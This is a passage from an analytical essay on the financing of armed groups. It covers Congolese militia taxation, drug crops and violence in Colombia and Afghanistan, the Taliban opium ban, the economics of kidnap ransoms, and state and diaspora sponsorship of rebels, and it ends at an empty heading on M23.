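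Armed groups can build elaborate administrations. In 2017 one militia, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about 16 adults for each member. It held a census, issued tokens as proof of payment, charged businesses a 10% tax on turnover, and tried people for theft and tax evasion.

The coltan boom had the opposite effect on village government. Armed groups in coltan areas dismantled the administrations and courts they had already set up, probably because a customs post brought in more revenue for less work. This supports a narrower version of the idea that money frees rebels from depending on civilians. Rebels can neglect villagers when they can tax output at a single point, but not when they have to collect from the people who earn the money.

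Villagers' welfare depended on which armed group controlled the village. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings (which require a costly bride price) and migration into the village. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled the village and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, while groups with foreign ties brought no gain. Armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper anyway, so he also used the 2003 peace agreement, which made several groups withdraw for reasons unrelated to any one village. This reduces the selection problem, but the agreement may also have changed trade and safety in those villages apart from its effect on withdrawals.

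Households can be better off under an armed group without supporting it. They considered the group controlling their village legitimate in 75% of episodes when it was a village self-defence militia, 69% when it was an army unit, 20% when it was a larger regional militia, and 17% when it was a foreign-linked group. Yet the welfare gain under militias came from the regional ones. People may prefer paying one armed group to being robbed by several, without thinking it has any right to the money.

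A bandit's restraint also depends on whether he expects to stay. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation in Congo that stopped rebels from taxing certain villages. The rebels then began plundering the people they had taxed. In an earlier version, *On the Ends of the State*, the researchers concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only while they have secure, long-term control of a place.

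### Does a more valuable drug crop bring more violence?

Coca and opium both need many workers, so a higher price should reduce violence through the opportunity-cost effect, as it did with coffee. But armed groups also tax both crops. The best-known studies of the two countries found opposite results.

Angrist and Kugler (2008), in *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?*, studied Colombia after coca growing moved there from Peru and Bolivia in the 1990s. The trigger was the disruption of the "air bridge", the flights that had carried coca paste into Colombia for processing, rather than a change in Colombia's own war. Rural areas where coca expanded became considerably more violent, while cities changed little. The economic gains were modest and came mostly from self-employment and from teenage boys working more. In a 2007 version, Angrist and Kugler reported that violence grew faster in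 departments (Colombia's provinces) where guerrillas were present before the coca, and suggested that fighters' efforts to take the profits had limited farmers' gains.

Gehring, Langlotz and Kienberger (2023), in *Stimulant or depressant?*, found that higher opium prices reduced conflict in Afghanistan and raised households' living standards. They combined changes in international drug prices with each district's suitability for growing poppy. An earlier version covering 2002 to 2014 attributes the fall in conflict partly to weak competition between armed groups over the crop. Gehring and Langlotz (2018) cite estimates that up to a seventh of Afghanistan's workforce depended on opium.

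In *Opium for the Masses?*, Lind, Moene and Willumsen (2014) argue for the reverse effect, that fighting leads Afghan farmers to plant more opium because it weakens law enforcement and damages the roads and irrigation that legal crops need. They measured fighting by the deaths of Western soldiers from hostile action. Deaths before the planting season predicted more opium in the area, while deaths after planting did not. This is good evidence for their argument, because the difference should not appear if the harvest caused the fighting.

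All three can be right. An invented example shows how the two Afghan findings fit together. Suppose a quiet district has 10 attacks a year and 100 hectares of poppy. Its neighbour has 40 attacks, and farmers there plant 500 hectares because fighting has wrecked the road to the wheat market. The opium price then doubles, more people find work in the fields, and attacks fall to 9 in the first district and 32 in the second. The higher price reduced violence in both districts, and reduced it more in the one with more poppy. But someone comparing the two on a map would probably blame the opium, because the district with more poppy still has far more violence.

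Colombia's different result could come from the number of armed groups competing for the crop. Guerrillas and paramilitaries fought each other for coca areas, so a larger crop gave them more to fight over, and it did little to raise most rural incomes. Gehring and colleagues would expect this, but a comparison of two countries can't establish it, because Colombia and Afghanistan also differed in their governments, their terrain and the foreign armies involved.

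The results of Gehring and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Sonin and Wright, who found that Taliban attacks increased after springs with good growing conditions for opium. Both studies cover Afghanistan in overlapping years, and good harvests and high prices should each help both farmers and the Taliban. Timing may explain some of the difference. Sonin and Wright looked at the months just after the harvest, when the field labourers had finished work, whereas a price rise that farmers see before they plant could create jobs over more of the year. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the effect of opium income on the Afghan war remains in dispute.

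These studies also measure violence, which is an imperfect guide to support. A poppy district might be quiet because farmers are too busy to fight, or because the Taliban control it so firmly that nobody challenges them.

### Destroying the crop

Felbab-Brown's argument implies that a government at war should leave labour-intensive drug crops alone until the fighting is over, because destroying them costs farmers their income and gives rebels something to protect them from. Her evidence comes mainly from interviews. Many coca farmers in Colombia told her they were attached to FARC only because it protected their fields from eradication. In Ayacucho, Peru, she saw perhaps five thousand growers occupy the area around the main square for several days to demand an end to eradication. She writes that eradication in Afghanistan pushed people towards the Taliban, and that the Obama administration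 stopped funding the centrally run programme.

She also argues that eradication doesn't work. By her count, in fifty years it had not cut any armed group's income enough to weaken the group substantially. FARC turned to kidnapping and to extorting gold miners, and followed coca farmers to new land. Thailand in the 1970s and Peru in the 1990s defeated insurgents without first cutting off their money.

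Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president from 2002 to 2010, argued the opposite, that suppressing coca would destroy FARC. FARC became much weaker while he was in office, and his government sprayed coca from the air on a large scale. But the army was also attacking FARC directly, and Felbab-Brown attributes the group's decline mostly to those attacks. We can't tell from Colombia's history alone which mattered more.

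Her claim about support is plausible, but governments tend to destroy crops in areas that guerrillas already control, so farmers there may have been loyal to the guerrillas, or afraid of them, before spraying began. Farmers living under FARC also had reasons to be careful about what they told a visitor. A better test would survey similar coca areas, some sprayed and some not, before and after the spraying.

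### The Taliban ban opium

In April 2022, eight months after taking power, the Taliban banned opium poppy, which they had taxed as insurgents. They gave religious reasons. They may also have needed the money less, because they now controlled the border crossings and could tax imports there, much as Congo's armed groups taxed coltan.

Afghan farmers planted about 232,000 hectares of poppy in 2022. The area fell by 95% in 2023, according to the UN Information Service (2024), and then rose slightly to 12,800 hectares in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 10,200 hectares, and the country produced 296 tonnes of opium, compared with about 6,800 tonnes in 2021. No campaign by the previous government or its foreign allies had achieved a comparable reduction.

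Farmers bore much of the loss from the Taliban's opium ban. In a survey of northern provinces by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), 85% of families had not fully replaced their lost poppy income, according to Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025). More than 40% of available farmland lay fallow, according to the BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025). Day labourers who used to harvest poppy had no opium to store, but people who had stored it did much better because the average price rose from under $100 a kilogram before the ban to about $570 in 2025.

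The high price also gave farmers a strong reason to break the ban. In 2026 they planted more than 43,000 hectares and produced just under 1,500 tonnes of opium, five times as much as the year before, according to the UNODC survey described in Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). Most of the increase came from the larger area, but better rains also raised the yield from 29 to about 34 kilograms per hectare. At the 2026 average price of $500 a kilogram, opium from one hectare was worth about $17,000, compared with less than $3,400 for the same yield before the ban. Farmers receive less than the average market price and have costs to pay, but few legal crops earn nearly as much.

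Many farmers hid poppy inside cereal fields or walled compounds, or planted at different times to avoid detection. Three-quarters of the crop was in the north-east, although the south-west had grown most of the poppy before the ban. Farmers interviewed for *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica 2026) described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Some Afghans had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy.

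The Taliban say they destroyed about 22,000 hectares of opium poppy in 2026, which UNODC could not verify. They also say the planted area was almost half as large as UNODC estimated, because UNODC failed to subtract the destroyed fields. UNODC replies that its estimate already accounts for them. Protests against eradication in the north-eastern province of Badakhshan left several people dead in May and June, according to local reports cited in UNODC's survey and relayed by ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026).

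Badakhshan meets most of Felbab-Brown's conditions for rebels to gain support. It is poor, poppy employs many people there, and the government is destroying the crop. But it lacks a strong insurgent group that can offer farmers protection, which may be why their anger has led to protests and clashes but not to a larger rebellion. Farmers seem to get some protection from the Taliban's own men. People interviewed for *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban*, a report by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, said that local Taliban authorities were not keen to enforce the ban. A commander in Argu district, one of the main opium areas, said that farmers had mostly kept poppy away from land beside the main roads. A commander who defies his leaders by leaving the remoter fields alone may win the same kind of loyalty that the Taliban once won from poppy farmers.

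## What do kidnap ransoms do for an armed group?

Kidnapping for ransom lets an armed group raise money without holding a mine or keeping farmers on its side. A group that taxes poppy or ore depends on thousands of people who keep working, while a kidnapping group needs a few guards and someone, often far away, who will pay for the hostage's release. It can take its hostages with it when the army comes, but it needs somewhere to hide them, sometimes for years, so ransom suits groups in deserts, mountains and forests better than groups in open country.

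Ransom money arrives in large, irregular sums, unlike the daily income from a customs post. A kidnapping may bring in nothing for months and then fund a year of fighting, or it may fail because the hostage dies or nobody will pay. Groups that kidnap foreigners also tend to run out of victims, because tourists, engineers and aid workers leave or hire guards after the first few cases.

### From capture to payment

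The kidnappers first have to convince a family, employer or government that they hold the hostage and that the hostage is alive. They usually demand far more than they expect to get, because they don't know what the other side can afford. The two sides then bargain for weeks or months. Somebody has to hand over the money before the hostage is freed, and no court will help if the kidnappers take the money and keep the hostage.

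Most hostages come home. The political scientist Gilbert (2018) reports in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* that more than 90% of Colombia's 40,000 hostages survived, as did 85% of al-Qaeda's. In *A Protection Model of Kidnapping*, the economist Shortland infers that something must govern the trade, because the large majority of kidnappings end in peaceful, commercial settlements. Hostages may survive partly because kidnappers who plan to kidnap again need a reputation for releasing people, since few families would pay a group that kills hostages even after being paid.

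In her 2019 book *Kidnap*, Shortland gives much of the credit to a small number of insurers at Lloyd's of London. A family would pay everything it has to free a relative. But kidnappers learn from a high ransom what the next hostage might be worth, and the insurers may have to pay for that one too, so they have a reason to hold prices down. They send consultants, who usually advise the family to start low and raise its offers in shrinking steps, such as 50, 80, 95 and 100, to suggest that the money is running out. The insurer normally reimburses the ransom afterwards, so the customer can offer only what it can raise. Insurers also share information about recent settlements, which makes them less likely to overpay.

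Governments don't have the same reasons to bargain hard. Even a large ransom is tiny next to a national budget, voters may have seen the hostage on television, and the higher ransom demands that follow mostly affect hostages from other countries. British law forbids insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists, so governments have often paid the ransoms in al-Qaeda's kidnappings.

### Kidnapping to enforce a tax

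In *The Logic of Kidnapping in Civil War*, Gilbert (2022) argues that Colombia's guerrillas kidnapped people mostly to enforce their protection rackets, which were their main source of funds, rather than just for the ransom. She bases this on interviews with former members of FARC and the National Liberation Army (ELN), as well as soldiers and police. If a group kidnaps a rancher who refuses to pay, it collects the missing tax many times over and frightens his neighbours into paying, whereas it gets no money from him if it kills him.

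FARC said much the same in public. In 2000 it announced "Law 002", a tax on anyone worth more than $1 million, and threatened to detain those who didn't pay.

Ransoms alone understate what kidnapping earns, because the threat of it also makes people pay extortion. For example, imagine a group that demands 2,000 a year from each of 1,000 ranchers and kidnaps one in twenty of those who refuse, for a ransom of 60,000. Refusing would cost a rancher 3,000 on average, besides the ordeal, so most would pay.

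| | Number | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ranchers who pay the tax | 960 | 1,920,000 |
| Ranchers who refuse | 40 | 0 |
| Refusers whom the group kidnaps | 2 | 120,000 |

Ransoms make up only about 6% of the group's income, but the other 94% depends on the threat of kidnapping. If the threat worked perfectly, the group would never have to kidnap anyone. A district with no kidnappings may therefore be one the guerrillas have left or one where everybody pays them.

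Gilbert predicts that groups that tax local people will kidnap more than groups that live on foreign support or donations. She also built a dataset of 1,882 armed groups worldwide and found that whether a group kidnapped was significantly correlated with how it was funded. This correlation extends beyond Colombia, but it can't show why any particular victim was taken. Her interviews with former guerrillas can, though the guerrillas have a clear motive to say they were punishing tax evaders rather than kidnapping for profit.

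By the late 1990s, Colombian guerrillas were stopping cars at roadblocks and holding travellers who looked rich enough to ransom, many of whom they had probably never tried to tax. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Kidnapping in Colombia* dates the start of indiscriminate kidnapping to the mid-1990s, when middle-class city-dwellers became targets. Before that, rural guerrillas could raise ransoms without harming farm production or their relations with peasants, and they usually extorted money from rich farmers.

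Kidnapping also created wealthy enemies for the guerrillas. In 1981 another guerrilla movement, M-19, kidnapped the sister of three leading members of the Medellín drug cartel. Traffickers responded by founding Death to Kidnappers, one of the private armies from which the paramilitaries grew. Tallies of FARC's ransom income don't include the cost of fighting the paramilitaries.

### The Sahara after 2003

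Foreigners crossing the Sahara owed no protection tax, and their kidnappers wanted the ransom itself. In early 2003 the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC), a small offshoot of a larger Islamist movement in Algeria's civil war, seized 32 European tourists in the Algerian desert. The Algerian army freed 17 of them in May. One hostage died in the heat, and the group released the other 14 in Mali in August. A 2014 *New York Times* investigation reported that Germany paid about €5 million for them and recorded the money as humanitarian aid.

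The GSPC was losing its war in northern Algeria at the time and probably had no more than several hundred fighters. At $3,000 per fighter per year, one of the figures used above for UNITA, €5 million would have supported around 1,800 fighters for a year. The group used northern Mali as a refuge, bought weapons and vehicles, and built ties with local families through gifts and marriages. In 2007 it became al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM).

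More kidnappings followed, and the ransom per hostage rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. The same investigation counted at least $125 million in ransoms paid to al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates from 2008 to mid-2014, most of it to AQIM. The governments involved generally denied paying. Gilbert names France, Spain and Switzerland as reportedly the worst offenders in Europe.

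In 2012 AQIM and its allies took over northern Mali. Ransoms probably helped them do it, but so did smuggling, a Tuareg rebellion, a coup in Mali's capital and the weapons that left Libya after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Without European ransoms, AQIM would probably have been weaker, but it's much less clear that the government would have kept control of northern Mali.

Ransoms also caused quarrels within the group. After the 2013 French intervention, Associated Press journalists found a letter in Timbuktu in which AQIM's leaders rebuked a commander, Mokhtar Belmokhtar, for accepting only €700,000 for two Canadian diplomats. He held the hostages, so he could make the deal himself. He broke away in late 2012 and led an attack on an Algerian gas plant a few weeks later. A ransom can therefore weaken a leader, as a scattered diamond field can, if the commander who holds the hostage also collects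 the money.

### Fifty million dollars for one hostage

AQIM's Saharan branch merged with several Malian groups in 2017 to form Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate that draws income from both ransoms and gold areas in the Sahel. In 2025 JNIM received about $50 million for a single hostage, according to UN experts cited in Reuters' *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* (August 2026). Security sources told Reuters that ransoms for foreigners are generally $4–6 million, so this one was roughly ten times the usual amount. To earn as much from a 10% tax on gold at the late-2025 price of about $4,000 an ounce, a group would have needed miners to dig nearly four tonnes.

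The experts monitor al-Qaeda and Islamic State for the Security Council. Their report, document S/2026/651, covers roughly mid-December 2025 to 9 June 2026, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. They wrote that the ransom played "a key role in financing the group's offensive across Mali". They named neither the hostage nor the payer, but three regional sources told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates paid and that an Emirati was among those released. An Emirati official didn't address the specifics and said the country was working to cut off extremist financing.

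Most of the money went to JNIM's *katibas*, the fighting units that make up the coalition. Some went to AQIM, which passed part of it to al-Qaeda's central leadership and to its branch in Yemen. So al-Qaeda's leaders were receiving money from the Sahel instead of sending it there. Sharing the ransom among the units may also have helped JNIM avoid a quarrel like AQIM's with Belmokhtar.

The UN estimates that JNIM has 7,000–8,000 fighters, so the ransom comes to about $6,700 per fighter. It would have supported all of them for a little over two years at $3,000 each a year, or for eight months at $10,000 a year. In April 2026 JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist group, attacked the capital and several other towns and killed the defence minister. They also captured the northern town of Kidal, according to an interview in CTC Sentinel (2026). In June JNIM offered millions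 of euros for information on where Mali's president and senior officers were. A group that spent its taxes as it collected them could hardly have made that offer.

The UN's claim warrants caution. JNIM was already gaining territory in mid-2025, according to the UN's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025). It began attacking fuel convoys in September 2025, the same month that, according to one press account, it seized an Emirati prince. The ransom therefore can't have started JNIM's expansion, though it may have made the 2026 attacks larger or earlier. JNIM's alliance with the Tuareg separatists probably mattered too, and money alone doesn't explain the alliance.

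The amount is also uncertain. According to the press account, which the blog Law in Action quotes, the Emirates paid "more than $20 million" for the prince, and the deal included the release of dozens of imprisoned Islamists. Both figures could be right if one covers more of the deal than the other. Reuters notes that the UN experts don't explain how they traced the money and that they rely partly on governments' intelligence services. *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), by the American research institute FDD, also states that the ransom reached al-Qaeda's senior leaders, but it summarises the same UN document, so it isn't independent evidence.

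### Does paying invite more kidnapping?

Britain and the United States have long refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers, partly on the theory that paying encourages more kidnapping. To test this, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three cohorts by how often they granted concessions. They then used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model to estimate how much kidnappers' past negotiating successes increase later kidnappings. The model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as a random count around an underlying rate, which can shift at dates estimated from the data, for instance when a new kind of terrorist group becomes active.

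Between 2001 and 2013, these successes led to 64–87% more kidnappings, depending on the cohort. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26–57%. Killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, which Brandt and colleagues attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. In *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) had already found that past concessions affected later kidnappings more than violent endings or deaths did. Brandt and Sandler worked on both studies, so the studies' agreement is weaker support than a similar result from an unconnected team would be.

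Secret payments are a serious problem for any such estimate, because kidnappers know about ransoms that researchers don't. Suppose four countries have the same number of travellers abroad. Two pay ransoms and suffer 20 kidnappings each, while two refuse and suffer 10 each, so paying doubles the number. If one of the payers keeps its ransoms secret, researchers will count it among the refusers, whose average rises to 13.3. Paying then appears to increase kidnappings by only 50%.

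Secrecy can also make paying ransoms appear to increase kidnappings when it doesn't. Suppose all four countries pay, but journalists discover this only in the two with 20 kidnappings, because they have more cases to investigate there. Paying would again appear to double the number of kidnappings, even though it had no effect. It's hard to know which of these errors is larger in the real data.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A group growing stronger may take more hostages and win more negotiations even if its earlier ransoms didn't encourage more kidnapping. Changepoints account for sudden shifts in the overall level of kidnapping but may miss gradual ones. Families and companies can also pay when a government refuses to, so kidnappers may still expect money for citizens of countries with strict policies.

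Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in a 2014 speech reported by The Times of Israel that the evidence that refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnapping was "meager and unconvincing". Between 2001 and the 2016 study, kidnappers seized 84 Americans, more than any other nationality, although the US government refused to pay. This is not strong evidence against deterrence, because many Americans work in dangerous places, some groups want publicity more than money, and the number might have been higher if the government had paid.

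### What refusing costs

Governments pay mainly because the hostage may be killed if they refuse. In 2014 Islamic State released French and Spanish captives after reported payments, and murdered Americans and Britons whose governments had refused to pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* argues that France's move towards a harder line in 2010 led to more deaths. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in its data came after a failed attempt that year to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker AQIM had kidnapped in Niger.

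But five of those twelve deaths, including Germaneau's, were connected to rescue attempts or threatened raids, so they don't show what happens when a government simply refuses to pay. France also kept paying some ransoms. And the death count is hard to interpret without the number of hostages, which may have risen after 2010.

If paying causes 75% more kidnappings, in line with the estimates of Brandt and colleagues, a country that would have 10 hostages under a policy of refusal has 17.5 under a policy of payment. If 10% of hostages die when the government pays, 1.75 of those 17.5 die. Refusing then saves lives only if fewer than 17.5% of the 10 hostages die. Refusing to pay a group like Islamic State in 2014 probably did not save lives by this measure. Refusal could save lives when kidnappers mainly want money and might settle with the family.

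This comparison covers only the hostages. Pax Christi Netherlands, a Catholic peace organisation, wrote of Colombia that paying may seem the only way to save the victim but "contributes directly to the war". Jenkins doubted that refusing to pay deters kidnappers but still thought governments had very sound reasons to refuse. Even if the $50 million had encouraged no further kidnappings, any part of it that JNIM spent on the April offensive helped to kill people in Mali, who had no say in whether to pay.

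## Does it matter whether the money is earned, sent by a state or raised abroad?

Some governments and emigrants send armed groups money because they want them to fight, whereas the European governments that ransomed hostages in the Sahara didn't want to strengthen the kidnappers. Such supporters can fund a group that controls no mines, taxes no farmers and holds no hostages, but they usually expect something in return and can stop paying.

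| Source | Who can stop it | What the payer wants | Need for local civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned locally from mines, crops or taxes | The enemy, by taking the area or blocking the trade | Protection, or to be left alone | High if many people's work produces the money, low if it comes from a few sites |
| Sent by a state | The sponsor | Influence over the group's aims, targets and peace terms | Low for money, though fighters still need shelter and information |
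| Raised abroad | Host governments, or donors who lose faith | Progress towards the cause, and sometimes safety for relatives | Low at home, but collectors need emigrants who are loyal or afraid |

### Why governments hire rebels

Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, treats state sponsorship as a way for a government to fight a rival by paying rebels inside the rival's country instead of sending its own army. Rebels cost less and know the terrain, and the government loses none of its own soldiers and can deny involvement. Salehyan distinguishes this from ordinary intervention, in which an outsider helps a rebellion that started for domestic reasons. When a government delegates a war, it makes the rebellion possible and has some control over the rebels' aims and tactics.

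Of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, 134 had a known foreign sponsor in the first period of their conflict, and another 30 allegedly had one. Sponsors sent troops to fight beside the rebels in only 20 cases. The count doesn't measure how much control each sponsor had, so some of the 134 may have received help without taking orders.

A sponsor has much the same problem with rebels that a rebel leader has with recruits. It can't be sure beforehand which group is competent and shares its aims, or easily see afterwards what the group does with the money. In the 1960s Jordan hosted Palestinian fighters, who raided Israel without permission, provoked Israeli reprisals and began running their own checkpoints and collecting taxes. Jordan drove them out after September 1970. Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila, who took power in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1997. He then expelled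 his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies.

Sponsors try to prevent this by choosing groups that share their ethnicity, placing advisers in rebel units and threatening to cut off supplies. That threat works only if the rebels can't survive without the sponsor. Salehyan therefore thinks some sponsors deliberately give enough to keep a rebellion going but not enough for it to win, which would be another reason outside money lengthens wars.

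A sponsor's threat to withdraw funding is also weaker if the group has another sponsor. Suppose a group needs 10 million a year to keep fighting. A government that supplies all of it can end the campaign by withdrawing, but if two governments supply 10 million each, the group can defy either one and carry on. UNITA had this advantage in Angola while both the United States and South Africa supported it.

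Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to get foreign support. They reason that very weak groups are a poor investment, while very strong ones have less need to accept a sponsor's conditions. Support was also more likely when rebels had sympathisers or ethnic kin abroad, and when the government they were fighting had an international rival or was receiving foreign help itself. Sponsors don't choose groups at random, so a sponsored group that does well may owe part of its success to the qualities that attracted the sponsor.

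### Do sponsored rebels treat civilians worse?

Weinstein's argument about easy money suggests that rebels with a foreign income should abuse civilians more, because they don't need villagers' food or taxes. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) tested this in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, using data on deliberate killings of civilians. They argue that a sponsor's money differs from diamonds because a sponsor can object to how the rebels behave. Their results support this, with less abuse where the sponsors were democracies and more where several states were paying, so that no single state could restrain the group.

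The result for democracies has another possible explanation. Democratic governments may avoid groups that are already notorious, and so have well-behaved clients without improving anyone's behaviour. Democratic sponsors have also supported abusive rebels, including the Contras in Nicaragua. The US Congress cut off military aid to the Contras in 1984, but Saudi Arabia gave them about $32 million while the ban was in force. This episode fits both parts of the argument, because a legislature could restrain one sponsor but a second sponsor reduced the effect.

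### How the Tamil Tigers taxed people abroad

India sponsored the Tamil Tigers in their early years, training and arming Tamil militants from 1983. But when it sent peacekeepers to Sri Lanka in 1987 to enforce an agreement with the government, the Tigers fought them. In 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, who had sent the troops as prime minister. The Tigers could survive the loss of India's support partly because the war had driven hundreds of thousands of Tamils abroad, many to Canada and western Europe.

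Collectors went from house to house asking for regular contributions and kept records of who had paid. The Tigers also drew money from shops, Hindu temples and a shipping business that carried ordinary cargo as well as weapons. Many Tamils gave willingly, since they had fled anti-Tamil violence and saw the Tigers as their only defenders. Others paid out of fear. *Funding the Final War* (Human Rights Watch, 2006) described a fundraising drive in late 2005 and early 2006 in which collectors asked many families in Canada for C$2,500–5,000 and some businesses for up to C$100,000. Collectors warned people who refused that it might not be safe for them to visit relatives in northern Sri Lanka. Some visitors to Tiger territory had their passports taken until they paid.

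This pressure depended on controlling territory in Sri Lanka. A family in Toronto had little to fear from a collector unless the Tigers could reach its relatives in Sri Lanka or stop family members at a checkpoint when they visited. Part of the Tigers' foreign income was therefore closer to a tax than a gift, and losing the north would have made it harder to collect.

Host governments were slow to act. Britain banned the Tigers in 2001, but the fundraising drive that Human Rights Watch described still reached British Tamils almost five years later. Canada and the European Union banned the group in 2006, and police in several countries then arrested fundraisers and arms buyers. The Tigers had already lost their eastern commander, Karuna, and over the same period the Sri Lankan army grew and the navy sank many of the ships that brought the Tigers' weapons. The army destroyed the Tigers in May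 2009. Nobody can say how much the bans contributed, but money held abroad was of little use to the Tigers once their ships couldn't land ammunition.

The Tigers show that a diaspora can pay for a war, but the evidence that large diasporas generally cause wars to restart is weak. Paul Collier thought the Tigers' case was typical. In *Economic Causes of Civil Conflict and Their Implications for Policy* (2000), he estimated that a country emerging from civil war had a 36% chance of renewed conflict if it had an unusually large diaspora in the United States, and 6% if it had an unusually small one. But a long and bloody war drives more people abroad and may also be more likely to restart, so a large diaspora could be a sign of the danger rather than its cause. Collier and Hoeffler tried to correct for this in their 2004 study and still found the effect. However, they counted emigrants in the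 United States, where relatively few Sri Lankan Tamils live, and had no data on donations to rebels. Emigrants also send money to their families, which could make joining an armed group less attractive.

### Did the end of Cold War aid push rebels into looting?

UNITA turned to diamonds, which fits the common claim that rebels in the 1990s took up diamonds and drugs because the superpowers had stopped paying them. But other groups that lost their sponsors stopped fighting. Renamo signed a peace agreement in Mozambique in 1992, after South African support had dwindled, and Salehyan argues that fear of losing American support pushed the Contras into peace talks.

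When some rebel groups stop fighting, the remaining ones can seem to have changed how they raise money. Suppose that eight of ten groups live on foreign aid and two on contraband. The aid is cut, and six of the eight make peace. Contraband now funds two of the four remaining groups, so its share has risen from 20% to 50%, although no group has switched to it.

State sponsorship also continued after the Cold War. Byman and colleagues (2001), in RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, examined 74 insurgencies active in that period and judged that state support had been important to 44 of them and diaspora support to 19. Neighbouring governments had replaced the superpowers as the typical sponsors.

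Jennifer Hazen's *What Rebels Want* (2013) explains why loot was a poor substitute for support from these neighbouring states. Drawing on the wars in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire, Hazen disputes the common assumption that rebels with valuables to sell can buy what they need when they need it. A commander with a bag of diamonds has to find a buyer, an arms dealer and a route for the weapons, usually through a country whose officials will let them pass. Any of these steps can fail mid-campaign. Even the RUF, with its rich diamond fields, relied on Charles Taylor for weapons. LURD reportedly ran short of ammunition outside Monrovia in June 2003 and attacked again in July after new supplies arrived through Guinea.

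Hazen therefore counts safe havens, arms and diplomatic support as resources alongside cash, and argues that rebels' access to all of these rises and falls during a war. She thinks rebels are most likely to accept a lasting settlement when they have no other option. Three wars in one region can't show how common this is, and UN arms embargoes during parts of these wars may have made rebels unusually dependent on neighbours for supplies. Still, the three wars are evidence against the idea that loot replaced sponsors, because the rebels needed a sponsor to make use of the loot. The end of superpower aid probably pushed some groups into looting, but only those that had both something to sell and a way to get supplies in.

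### The Allied Democratic Forces after Islamic State's money

The Allied Democratic Forces (ADF) are a more recent case of a group losing outside funding. They began as Ugandan rebels, moved to eastern Congo and pledged allegiance to Islamic State in 2019. UN experts established that Islamic State was funding them, according to Africanews' *UN experts say ADF financed by Islamic State group* (2023). Islamic State acted much like a state sponsor, though it isn't a recognised government. ADF Magazine's *Islamic State Group Funds Terror Along DRC-Uganda Border* (2023), published by the US military's Africa Command, linked Islamic State's money to the growing brutality of the ADF's attacks.

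The Sentry, an American organisation that investigates the finances of armed conflicts, reported in October 2026 that the ADF now gets most of its revenue from gold. According to The Straits Times' *Gold smuggling funds Islamic State-linked insurgency in eastern Congo, report says*, The Sentry estimates the income from mines in one area of North Kivu province at $1 million to $1.6 million a year. It says the group has relied less on Islamic State since late 2024, when the US sanctioned people who moved money for it. According to a summary on the news site allAfrica, the ADF is present at seven of the province's 22 main gold mines and also funds itself through kidnapping, looting and levies on cocoa farms.

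The dates only partly fit the explanation that the ADF turned to loot because it lost its sponsor. A representative of a mining cooperative told Reuters that the ADF had moved into his area in mid-2024, some months before the sanctions. Congolese and Ugandan military operations had been driving it into remote mining districts since late 2021. These operations may have pushed the ADF towards the gold before it lost Islamic State's money, and the loss then made the gold more important.

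The sums are modest. At $3,000 per fighter, the assumption used above for UNITA, $1.6 million would support about 530 people for a year. The ADF may need less per fighter because it forces some miners to work for it, though it pays others. There are no reliable figures for how much Islamic State used to send, so it isn't clear whether gold has replaced all of that income or only part of it.

Accounts of the ADF's finances differ. The Sentry calls the group financially resilient. Friends of the Congo's *Eastern DRC*, which summarises a UN experts' report, describes an "unprecedented financial crisis" and attributes this to operations against Islamic State in Somalia, the ADF's main source of outside money. Those operations have been severe. Axadle's *UN Security Council says Puntland State offensive has sharply weakened Islamic State* gives a UN estimate of 150–250 remaining Islamic State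 members in Somalia, compared with an American estimate of 1,200–1,500 in 2025. Both accounts of the ADF could be true if it can still pay for scattered attacks but no longer for what it did before.

If foreign money frees rebels from needing civilians, losing it should make them treat civilians better. The ADF has begun issuing receipts to cocoa farmers and travel permits to people on the roads, as a stationary bandit might. But according to the same summary of the UN report, it has also kidnapped large numbers of civilians and killed captives who couldn't pay. Needing people's money did not lead the group to seek their consent, perhaps because it moves too often to count on taxing next year's harvest. Titeca and Salvaggio (2026) argue in *Beyond the Jihadist Label* that the violence attributed to the ADF has several drivers, and they describe attacks by "fake ADF", so the group's behaviour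 should be judged with some caution.

### M23's taxes, minerals and Rwandan backing

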